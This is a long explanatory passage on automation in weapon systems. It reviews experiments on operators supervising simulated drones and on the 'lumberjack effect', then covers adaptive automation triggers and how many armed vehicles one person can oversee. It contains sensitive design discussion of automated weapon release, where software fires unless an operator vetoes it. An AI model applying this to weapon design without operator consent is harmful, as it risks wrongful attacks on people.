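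This makes the rules flexible only as far as states can agree on the exceptions. In the Geneva talks, one government could block an exception for a new missile shield. The default would then require an operator to pick each incoming rocket from a list, which would make the shield useless. Governments that own such shields would probably insist that the text include their exceptions before they joined. Amoroso and Tamburrini also consider a treaty negotiated elsewhere, like the one that banned anti-personnel mines. Willing states could agree on exceptions more easily there, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

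## What happens to operators when the level of automation rises?

Sharkey objects to weapons that need only a person's approval, partly because he predicts that an operator who sees a single proposed target will tend to accept it. Experimenters can test such predictions by keeping the level of automation fixed within each trial, varying it between trials or groups, and comparing how well people perform. Trials in which the level changes partway through raise separate questions.

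### Three ways to supervise several drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an early comparison of manual control, management by consent and management by exception for drones. Participants supervised up to four simulated aircraft, and the experimenters also varied the accuracy of the software's advice. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness of the three levels. The results for management by exception were mixed, and Ruff and other colleagues found no such difference between levels in a later experiment.

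Cummings and Mitchell see a weakness in both experiments. Controlling a drone involves three nested tasks: keeping it in the air, navigating, and managing the mission with its sensors and weapons. If a single level of automation covers all three, its benefit might come from relieving the operator of steering rather than from changing who approves a shot. In their own experiment, they automated the flying completely, gave every operator the same moderate help with navigation, and varied only the help with managing the mission.

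### Four aircraft on a timetable

Cummings and Mitchell recruited twelve people for their experience with drones, the military or flying. They were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, with an average age of 26. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Every target had a time window, as a real target might if friendly forces were in the area at other times. Operators could request a delay, and were more likely to get one the earlier they asked. Orders and questions from commanders arrived by text chat.

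Three people worked with each of four kinds of decision support:

| Decision support | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired | Nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times and next actions | Operator | 1 |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | Operator | 2 |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and suggested changes to the schedule | Operator | 4 |
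| Super-active | The timeline, with a warning up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing | Computer, unless the operator vetoed it | 6 |

Each person completed two half-hour sessions that ran at about four times real speed. The quieter session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a new target, and the busier one had 13. Operators scored points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage. They lost points for hitting wrong targets, flying into threats and bringing drones home late.

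Scores were clearly lower in the busy session. The effect of the decision support was less certain. If it made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100, and the usual cutoff is 5. The four groups did not differ significantly in the quiet session, but the active group did worse than the other three in the busy one.

The active display muted the colours of everything except the predicted busy periods. Its predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to come true and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to, but overloaded operators treated them all as equally probable. They kept requesting delays to smooth out the schedule for all four drones, and this extra work created by the software took their attention away from the attacks already under way.

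Cummings and Mitchell regard active support as the closest match to management by consent, so they report a conflict with the 2002 result. But their active software recommended changes to a timetable, while the operator still armed and fired every weapon. Moving up from active to super-active support also adds one kind of help but removes the predictions and recommendations, so the experiment is better evidence about four particular designs than about four amounts of automation.

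Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed. In a longer report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that most of the drones' waiting time came from operators' lack of situation awareness. They infer a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

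### Firing on a cancelled target

The most important result for a weapon designer is that the 12 operators destroyed eight targets that commanders had cancelled by chat, seven of them in the busy session. This happened when an operator missed or forgot the message. Each operator nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, which gives error rates of 7 out of 36 and 1 out of 24. The true number of chances depended on where each operator had sent the drones.

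The super-active group did best on questions about the current situation, probably because its members had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch the screens. But they destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to complacency, since these operators let the computer fire without checking each release against the latest orders, and call it a possible case of automation bias. They conclude that management by exception can improve overall performance and may suit reconnaissance, but may be unsuitable for releasing weapons. Mitchell and colleagues describe the wrongly destroyed targets as friendly and the errors as catastrophic.

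This is weak evidence of bias. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with eight errors among four groups of three people, one forgetful person could change the ranking. The manual group, which had no automatic firing to rely on, also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. Overload could explain its errors and perhaps some of the super-active group's.

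Cummings's Tomahawk experiment tested for automation bias more directly and found that wrong recommendations made operators less accurate. Those operators had to approve a wrong recommendation to make the mistake, whereas an operator under management by exception can make one by doing nothing. Requiring approval therefore changes how automation bias leads to a wrong attack but doesn't remove the bias.

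The drone simulation also shows how an automated attack can go wrong when the software works as designed. Before firing, the computer checked that the drone was at its assigned target, armed and within the time window. A drone could pass all three checks even if its target had been cancelled, because the cancellation came in a chat message that only the operator could act on. A test of the software's reliability would therefore not reveal the problem.

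### Eighteen experiments together

Experiments with a dozen participants are rarely conclusive on their own. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments from several fields. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, the measure that combines levels and stages.

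Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
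| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the operator takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but worse performance after the automation broke down. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 defence of the meta-analysis, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Results varied considerably between experiments, though. Workload ratings fell as automation increased in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

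The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also helps to select an action. In these, the level of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that people lose familiarity with the situation when a machine chooses actions for them. If a failed takeover would be serious, the advice is to keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions. The meta-analysis gives little support to the simpler rule that medium levels are best, since each increase in automation appeared to have some drawback.

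In the hypothetical aircraft that hunts for a radar truck, this boundary lies between showing the operator a 90 per cent match and proposing an attack on the truck. Management by consent is already past it. The American directive draws its main line at a higher level of automation, between management by consent and management by exception. There may be good legal reasons for that line, but the meta-analysis does not show that operators' performance changes abruptly there.

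The figure of −0.90 is also weaker than it looks, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments. The other four have no result for performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and published one as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The two experiments are a reason to take the boundary seriously, but other groups would have to find it too before a designer could rely on it.

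The method has two further limits. It treats any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment that misses a real effect enters the average as a zero. The drone experiment, with 12 participants, contributed two zeros, for performance and situation awareness. The meta-analysis also measures situation awareness both by operators' answers to questions and by errors such as following wrong advice. These measures conflicted in the drone experiment, where the group with the best answers about the current situation also let through many of the wrong attacks.

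### Professionals in the simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis says little about complex work. They had spent two decades on simulator studies of process control, including nuclear control rooms, and had seldom seen operators behave as such models predict. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four and added a nuclear experiment of their own, and in 2018 they added another in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In the resulting comparison, a dash means that there is no entry:

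| Task | Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone routing | Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Attacks with four drones | Students and military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic control | Controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airliner cockpit | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |
| Nuclear procedures, first experiment | Mostly engineers | +1 | 0 | 0 |
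| Nuclear procedures, second experiment | Licensed operators | 0 | – | +1 |

The pattern from the meta-analysis is hard to find in this table. Neither drone experiment shows a benefit for routine performance, and in the routing task people did worse with more automation. The table also has many gaps. Only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a failure, so it can't show whether professionals generally cope better when automation breaks down. The attack experiment also doesn't fully belong in the table, because its participants included students.

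Both nuclear experiments took place in 2002, and Jamieson and Skraaning later reanalysed the data. The experiments tested software that guides operators through written procedures, at several degrees of automation. In the first, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no effect on their workload, situation awareness or handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest some reasons for caution, including that the participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the software.

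The second experiment used crews of licensed operators in a full simulator in Norway. The degree of automation had no clear effect on response times, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts, but operators more often reported feeling out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a formal test of the model with expert operators, apparently using the same data, and concludes that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

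### Which failure counts?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people deal with faults should help then, and more of it may help more. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the software itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the hypothetical aircraft, the stuck valve corresponds to a missile that fails to launch, not to software that mistakes a delivery van for a radar truck.

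This is their best objection, because an operator who handles a stuck valve well may still follow a wrong instruction from the software. They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off. Confusingly, the earlier comparison lists a zero for routine performance in what seems to be the same experiment.

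Eight crews may also be too few to detect a difference in how well people handle failures. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated some of this criticism in 2018, when they pointed out that experiments with similar methods in the same laboratory had found the expected effects, and that their awareness measure had responded to changes in the scenarios. This makes it less likely that the experiment was insensitive, but it doesn't answer the objection about the valve.

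Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and call its relevance to such settings an open question. It therefore doesn't rule out that expert crews can safely take over from highly automated software, though Jamieson and Skraaning haven't shown that they can. Anyone who uses either result to justify a particular weapon design has the burden of proof.

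Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found results more favourable to automation in a realistic, complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, both in normal operation and during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. They also found that a middle level could provide much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

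### From students to weapon crews

Recent research has moved mostly towards cars and chatbots. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes earlier findings on workload as mixed. Automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload in some studies and with about the same workload as manual driving in others. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to people who use generative AI. It also claims that researchers established the effect only in trained operators. This is misleading if "trained operators" means professionals, since most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students. No replication with weapon crews appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

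Students may be adequate substitutes for trained operators. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments to develop a way of studying common control-room tasks with novices while balancing realism against laboratory control. Everyone has limited attention and memory, so a display that misleads an overloaded student may also mislead an operator in a military control station. The meta-analysis found no sign that experience changed the trade-off, but it included only three experiments on experts and could easily have missed an effect.

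Weapon crews differ from these participants in ways that could help or hurt. They train for much longer and can learn their equipment's typical mistakes. They may also work in teams, where one person can catch another's error, while operators in the drone experiment worked alone. But a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, and its members may be tired or under fire. Participants in the drone experiment risked a lower score and missing out on a $50 prize for the best performer. Fear of killing the wrong people might make a real operator more careful, or more reluctant to overrule software that an expert designed.

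Designers therefore can't use averages from these experiments to predict how often a particular crew will accept a wrong target. The specific faults that the experiments reveal are more useful to them. For instance, cancelled orders should reach the software that controls firing, and a display should distinguish a likely prediction from a doubtful one. Both changes would make sense even if the lumberjack effect did not apply to professionals.

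Rare errors are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target once in 200 times and each participant sees 20 proposals. About 90 per cent of participants would never see an error (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the experimenters would learn almost nothing about how people respond to one. If they raise the error rate to one in ten, participants will see about two errors each, but they may also learn to distrust the software. A weapon crew that has approved 199 correct proposals in a row has seen no errors in that run to make it wary.

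## How does adaptive automation decide when to shift?

The experiments in the previous section kept the level of automation fixed during each trial, and more automation usually helped in one way and hurt in another. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid a permanent choice between an overloaded operator and an uninvolved one. The machine takes over work when the operator has too much to do and gives it back when she has time, so it needs a reliable trigger for each change.

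### From adaptive aiding to the Navy's cockpits

The engineer William Rouse proposed the idea in the 1970s and later called it adaptive aiding. In 1977 he described a scheme in which a computer and an operator would share several tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. Rouse recalled that the first pilots to hear of it, in 1974 and 1975, reacted with anything from caution to "outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots fairly positive.

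In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (1992), a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues compared ways of triggering a shift in automation in a fighter cockpit. They argued that fixed automation suits an average pilot under an average load, so it takes away work that a very good pilot could have done. Adaptive automation would respond to the individual pilot and the current situation, and regular manual work would preserve the pilot's skills. They acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably shown that it worked in the laboratory, the simulator or the cockpit. The Navy followed the report with interim guidelines, which Morrison edited in 1993 as *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*.

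### The control loop

Adaptive automation works in a loop, rather like a thermostat. Suppose an operator supervises two uncrewed aircraft and also sorts the images they send back:

1. **Measure.** Software records something about the operator or the mission, such as how quickly she answers alerts.
2. **Estimate workload.** It converts the measurement into an estimate of how busy she is.
3. **Compare.** It checks the estimate against a threshold.
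4. **Change the automation.** If the estimate crosses the threshold, the software starts sorting the images itself.
5. **Inform the operator.** A message or a change on the screen shows her that it has done so.
6. **Return the task.** When her workload falls, she gets the images back.

The goal is a moderate workload, so the loop may also give an operator more to do if she has so little work that her attention drifts.

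The last two steps are easy to neglect. An operator who misses the message may think she is still doing a task the software has taken over, or that the software is still doing one it has returned to her. She also has to catch up on a task before she can resume it. In three experiments with 40 people each, Rowan (2023, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*) found that workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Each switch therefore adds some of the workload that the loop is supposed to reduce.

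### Critical events

The simplest trigger is an event in the mission, which doesn't require an estimate of workload. When a pilot begins an attack run, for example, the aircraft might automate all its defences on the assumption that he is about to be busy. Parasuraman and colleagues describe three versions. Emergency logic acts without the pilot, for instance when an enemy missile is dangerously close. Executive logic carries out the preparations but leaves the final decision to the pilot. Display logic only handles less important information on the screens so that he can concentrate on the rest.

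The main example is Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for directing a warship's radar and missiles. The ship's commander chooses rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. At the time, the system had three modes. In manual mode, operators controlled everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepared a missile when a particular event occurred, such as an enemy aircraft reaching a specified range, but an operator still pressed the fire button. In fully automatic mode, which was for attacks that left no time to react, the ship's defences worked without an operator.

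Commanders can write event-based rules calmly before a battle and tie them to their tactics. But these rules don't measure workload, so they may trigger a shift when the operator has plenty of time, or fail to trigger one when the operator is overloaded. Rules may also interact in ways their writers did not foresee, so the designers of Aegis kept the set small enough for a planner to understand.

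### Operator performance

A second kind of trigger uses the operator's performance, such as response times or missed alerts. Crystal Miller, a US Air Force officer, tested two versions in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (2013). Thirty-two volunteers supervised simulated drones, planned routes, watched for unidentified aircraft and counted symbols in images. Only the image task's level of automation changed. At the lowest of three levels, participants chose from eight answers. The middle level highlighted one of the eight. The highest showed only the recommended answer and accepted it after 20 seconds unless the participant responded first, which amounts to management by exception.

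For one group, the software compared each response with an expected time, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image. A slow response added one point to a tally, and a fast one subtracted a point. The tally started at 2, and the software raised the level of automation when the tally reached 5 and lowered it when the tally reached 0. For the other group, more important tasks counted for more points, so a single slow response to an unidentified aircraft could raise the level.

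The weighted version changed the level seven to nine times in an average 15-minute trial, compared with about four times for the unweighted one. Accuracy on the images was nearly the same, at 69 and 68 per cent. The weighted version surprised participants less often, even though it changed the level more often. The weighting probably made the changes easier to understand, but Miller found no clear improvement in performance.

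Operators can also manipulate a performance trigger. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, one participant rushed through the easy task, clicking on warning lights, to keep the level of automation low and appear to be doing well. As a result, the participant's performance on the harder image task suffered.

Performance can fall because of poor training, fatigue or a sensible decision to ignore a minor task, and a performance trigger responds to all of these as if they were overload. Performance can also stay high while an operator works at a pace she cannot sustain, in which case the trigger does not detect the overload until she begins to make errors.

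### Physiological signals

A supervisor may think hard for minutes without pressing a button, which gives a performance trigger little to measure. Sensors can record her heartbeat, pupils, gaze or brain activity continuously. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and NASA researchers used it to calculate an engagement index:

engagement index = β / (α + θ)

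Each Greek letter stands for the power of the signal in a range of frequencies. Theta (θ) covers 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha (α) 8 to 13, and beta (β) 13 to 22. Earlier research had linked stronger beta activity to arousal, and the combination of weaker beta and stronger theta to poor attention. If beta has a power of 12 units, alpha 10 and theta 14, the index is 12 / (10 + 14) = 0.5. If beta rises to 15 while alpha falls to 8 and theta to 12, the index rises to 15 / (8 + 12) = 0.75, which suggests that the person has become more engaged.

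Pope, Bogart and Bartolome first tried the index in a closed loop, where the measurement changes the task and the task then affects the measurement. They tested only six people in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*. Freeman (1995) repeated the test in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* with 36 students, who used a joystick to correct errors in a tracking task. The computer calculated the index from four electrodes over a 40-second window and updated it every two seconds.

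In one condition, the computer took over the tracking when the index was rising and gave it back when the index was falling. This is negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat, and it should keep engagement near a middle value. The other condition reversed the rule. With this index, negative feedback produced more switches than the reversed rule, as predicted. Two simpler indices, β/α and 1/α, showed no consistent pattern.

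Tracking also improved slightly, with an average error of 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under the reversed rule, a difference of about 8 per cent. Technical problems limited these data to 18 people, and the reversed rule did roughly the opposite of what a designer would want. The experiment offers modest evidence that the index can guide shifts in a simple task. It provides no evidence that pilots would do better with the loop than with ordinary fixed automation, because it did not compare the two.

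Freeman's loop also responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its value, so a drowsy person whose index had just begun to recover would lose the task. He suggested testing absolute values and different window lengths. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* reports another such closed loop, which could moderate people's engagement and was sensitive to an increase in their tasks.

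In work closer to weapons, Berka and colleagues evaluated an EEG measure of workload on five people working as identification supervisors in a simulated Aegis system (*Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment*). The study was a first step towards a closed loop, but five people are too few to show how well the measure would work for other crews.

A high engagement index does not always mean overload, because an operator may also score high when she is concentrating well on a difficult identification. Taking that task away would interrupt the work she should be doing. Parasuraman and colleagues add that a useful measure must identify which mental capacity is under strain. A pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still cope easily with spoken messages, so automating the radio would do little for him.

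### Predictive models

A model can estimate workload before the operator makes a mistake. One approach treats tasks as a queue that the operator works through one at a time. If six images arrive each minute and each takes eight seconds, the operator has 48 seconds of work. Two messages at ten seconds each bring the total to 68 seconds of work per minute, so the queue will grow unless the software takes over some of the work. Other models infer what the operator intends to do, as the Army's helicopter associate did, or predict which tasks will interfere with each other because both require the operator to look at something.

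These models need no sensors on the operator, but they depend on accurate assumptions about people and missions. Parasuraman and colleagues report the objection that an enemy will deliberately act in ways a model does not predict.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) addresses shared control between people and machines such as cars. An algorithm learns a model of a driver from the behaviour of a much more complex computer simulation. A second program then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe against anything the modelled driver can do. The safety guarantee holds only if the real driver behaves like the model, and the case study used a simplified driving scenario with no human participants. The method could show a designer what the software would need to know about an operator, but someone would still have to collect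 that information.

Designers can combine triggers, for example by changing the automation only when a threat appears and the operator responds slowly. Combining triggers does not remove errors.

### One threshold or two?

Suppose the software shows the operator a test light every 20 seconds and keeps a running detection score. After each light, it multiplies the old score by 0.8 and adds 20 points if she noticed the light. Recent results therefore count more than old ones, and the score of an operator who notices every light approaches 100.

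She starts with a score of 70 and then misses every third light for a while. In the fourth column below, which uses a single threshold, the software sorts the images whenever the score is below 70. In the last column, the software takes over when the score falls below 60 and returns the task only when the score rises above 80.

| Light | Noticed? | Score | Who sorts, with one threshold | Who sorts, with two thresholds |
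|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 56.0 | Software | Software |
| 2 | Yes | 64.8 | Software | Software |
| 3 | Yes | 71.8 | Operator | Software |
| 4 | No | 57.5 | Software | Software |
| 5 | Yes | 66.0 | Software | Software |
| 6 | Yes | 72.8 | Operator | Software |
| 7 | No | 58.2 | Software | Software |
| 8 | Yes | 66.6 | Software | Software |
| 9 | Yes | 73.3 | Operator | Software |
| 10 | Yes | 78.6 | Operator | Software |
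| 11 | Yes | 82.9 | Operator | Operator |

With one threshold, the task switches between her and the automation six times in the first nine lights, or three minutes, even though her performance stays about the same. With two thresholds, it switches twice. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that rapid switching could itself harm performance, because a person needs time to get back into the routine of a task.

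A minimum dwell time, the shortest period allowed between two changes, adds further protection. If she had noticed four lights in a row after the first miss, her score would have reached 82 and the task would have returned after only 80 seconds. Two more misses would then have taken it away again 40 seconds later. With a dwell time of two minutes, the software would have kept the task 40 seconds longer before returning it. But applying the same dwell time after the task returned could leave her without help for up to two minutes if she became overloaded, so it may be better to delay only the return.

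The score also reacts slowly. If an operator with a score of 95 suddenly stops noticing lights, the score falls to 76, 60.8 and then 48.6, so the software needs three misses, and up to a minute, to detect the overload. If each new light counted for half of the score, a single miss would be enough, but a miss caused by a brief distraction, such as a sneeze, would also register as overload.

### False alarms and missed overloads

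A false alarm gives the automation work that the operator was handling. She loses track of the task and spends effort noticing the change and later resuming the work. A missed overload leaves her with too much to do, so she may overlook a threat or a cancelled order. How much each error matters depends on how often it occurs, and a high accuracy figure can be misleading.

Suppose the software checks the operator 180 times an hour and she is overloaded at 9 of those checks. A sensor catches 90 per cent of overloads and raises a false alarm at 10 per cent of the other checks. A second sensor has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's.

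| Rule | Overloads caught per hour | Overloads missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8.1 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Both sensors must agree | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Either sensor is enough | 8.9 | 0.1 | 32.5 |

With one sensor that is right nine times out of ten, about two thirds of the alarms are false. Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the missed overloads. Real sensors would probably do worse, because their errors are rarely independent. For example, heat or fear could both disturb a heart monitor and slow the operator's responses.

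### New people and real missions

Measured accuracy also depends on whose data the researchers used. Software trained on recordings of 20 people and tested on other recordings of the same people may have learned their individual peculiarities. A better test is to train it on 19 people and check it on the twentieth. Parasuraman and colleagues expected a physiological system to need a separate profile for each pilot, which would have to remain valid when the pilot was tired or ill.

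Miller's experiment shows that a threshold can fit new people poorly even when the system doesn't use physiological sensors. Earlier studies had suggested that participants would take 6 to 9 seconds to notice an unidentified aircraft. Her participants averaged 3.8 seconds for the aircraft they noticed, so the software counted even a typical response as faster than expected, which pushed the automation toward a lower level.

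Vibration, movement and electrical noise in cockpits and control stations can corrupt a weak EEG signal. No accuracy figure for workload sensing in weapon crews on real missions appears to have been made public in 2025 or 2026. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest gaze and facial expression as possible indicators of workload, but they used a simulated driver, so the accuracy of those indicators for a real person remains unknown from their work. A designer would therefore need to test workload sensing in conditions close to those of a mission, with crews whose data were not used to set the thresholds.

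### Sorting images and approving a shot

The software can shift a whole task, part of one, or only the display. In image sorting, it might sort all the images, discard only the empty ones and leave the rest to the operator, or move the most urgent to the top of her screen. The smaller changes leave her with more work but keep her better informed.

People may also adapt more easily to some shifts than to others. In a simulated air traffic control experiment that Miller describes, people made better use of adaptive automation when it helped with actions than when it helped with cognitive decisions. If that also applies to weapons, the decision to approve an attack is a poor candidate for adaptive automation.

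Mistakes in image sorting are also easier to correct. If the software takes over sorting because of a false alarm and puts a picture of a radar truck in the wrong folder, the operator can look through the folder later, provided the software has kept everything. If the software takes over approval to fire, the aircraft moves from management by consent to management by exception, and the software may mistakenly fire a missile that nobody can call back.

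When the automation can shift approval to fire, even a correct overload alarm is dangerous, as in the earlier example of the overloaded operator with two aircraft. A more accurate sensor would more reliably start countdowns when she is least able to veto them. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to make every effort to require the pilot's consent to the automation's actions, with rare exceptions for immediate threats to life. Such an exception might cover a missile about to hit the aircraft, but an attack on a parked radar truck can usually wait. The software could instead reduce the operator's workload by sorting the images and holding the second aircraft's proposal until she has dealt with the first, without changing who approves the attack.

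## Does adaptive automation help one operator supervise several armed vehicles?

One person can supervise several vehicles only if each of them can work without her for a while. Fan-out is the number of vehicles she can supervise at a required level of performance. A common estimate is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The number of vehicles one operator can supervise, called the fan-out, depends on three times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably without the operator's attention, interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, and waiting time is how long the vehicle waits before the operator starts. Adaptive automation could raise the fan-out by taking over some of the operator's work when several vehicles need attention at once.

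### Queues and countdowns

Suppose each aircraft can search on its own for 120 seconds and then needs the operator for 20 seconds. While one aircraft searches, she has time for six others (120 / 20), which gives a fan-out of seven. But this works only if the aircraft need her one at a time. If three need her at the same moment, they wait 0, 20 and 40 seconds, an average of 20.

| Average wait | Calculation | Fan-out |
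|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 120 / (20 + 0) + 1 | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 | 4 |
| 40 seconds | 120 / (20 + 40) + 1 | 3 |

Each extra aircraft lengthens the queue for the operator's attention, so a designer who plans for seven aircraft using the waiting time measured with two will underestimate the delays.

Software that sorts the images might halve the interaction time to 10 seconds. Three simultaneous calls would then wait 10 seconds on average, and the fan-out would return to seven. However, in the formula, time an operator spends examining a target lowers the fan-out just as time spent on routine messages does. If she approved every target after five seconds, with hardly a look, the same calculation would give a fan-out of 13, so a high fan-out is not evidence that she controls the attacks well.

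The formula also assumes that a vehicle in the queue waits for the operator. That is true under management by consent, but not under management by exception with a 20-second countdown. If three aircraft propose targets at once and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine each, all three countdowns end as she finishes the first. The other two aircraft then attack targets she has not examined.

### From one vehicle to twelve

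*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) lists the maximum number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of several earlier simulations, which ranged from 1 to 12. When software helped with navigation and the operator approved its proposals for the mission, the maximum was four or five. It reached eight or more only when navigation was automated to at least the level of management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator intervenes.

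The highest number of vehicles per operator, 12, came from a study of Tomahawk missiles in which software did all the flying and navigation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues still rated its mission decisions as management by consent, meaning the software acts only if the operator approves. This suggests that designers can raise the number of vehicles considerably without giving up operator approval, although a one-way missile also needs less attention than a drone that has to return.

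These numbers are rough because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues estimated the levels of automation after the fact, and most of the original studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In a separate model of drones attacking air defences, performance was best with two to four aircraft and declined markedly beyond about five. The model's listed penalties included fuel use, missed targets and delays but not wrongly destroyed targets, so it is a poor guide to how many armed aircraft a person can supervise before such errors become common.

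*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a universal limit on the number of vehicles per operator as impractical, because the number depends so heavily on the task, the controls and the vehicles' behaviour. Experiments on adaptive automation usually avoid this problem by giving every operator the same number of vehicles and changing only the automated help.

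### Help with finding targets

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports the most detailed reconnaissance experiment. Sixteen young adults each supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle in a series of five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets in the aircraft's images, and they helped the ground vehicle whenever it stopped. They also answered radio messages and pressed a key if they noticed an icon move on the map.

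People easily miss such movements on a busy screen. In a preliminary experiment, 16 other participants noticed 35 per cent of the movements, and only 13 per cent when a status bar flashed at the same time. An operator who misses a movement may have lost track of an enemy unit.

Halfway through a mission, after four icon movements in the map task, the software checked how many the participant had noticed. If it was fewer than half, target recognition software identified the targets for the rest of the mission. Parasuraman and colleagues compared this adaptive help with fully manual work and with "static" automation, which gave everyone the same help at the halfway point. They did not test randomly timed help.

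| Measure | Manual | Help for everyone | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than manual work. Adaptive help was also better than help given to everyone for noticing map changes and reducing workload, but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. The paper reports the extra gain in noticing map changes as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another. Its averages give about 35 per cent (57.8 / 42.9 ≈ 1.35).

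Parasuraman and colleagues credit the extra gain to help that responds to the individual, but their data make this hard to accept. The 16 participants each flew four adaptive missions, and the software withheld help in only four of the 64. In the other 60, which included all the adaptive missions with a high task load, participants received the same help at the same point as everyone in the static condition. Leaving out the participants who received no help did not change the statistical conclusions. Chance or some unreported difference between the conditions could explain the gain, so another laboratory would need to reproduce it.

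The experiment also tested only one simple shift, in which the software came on once and stayed on until the end, so participants never had to take the task back. Parasuraman and colleagues analysed the accuracy of target identification only before the software took over. The results therefore do not show whether participants would have noticed if the software had labelled a harmless vehicle as an enemy.

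### Help by performance or by the clock

Calhoun, Ruff and their colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran several experiments with ALOA, the drone simulator whose designers had defined separate levels of automation for tasks including weapon control. The experiments varied only the level for image analysis. Ruff and Calhoun summarise the results without giving the size of the effects.

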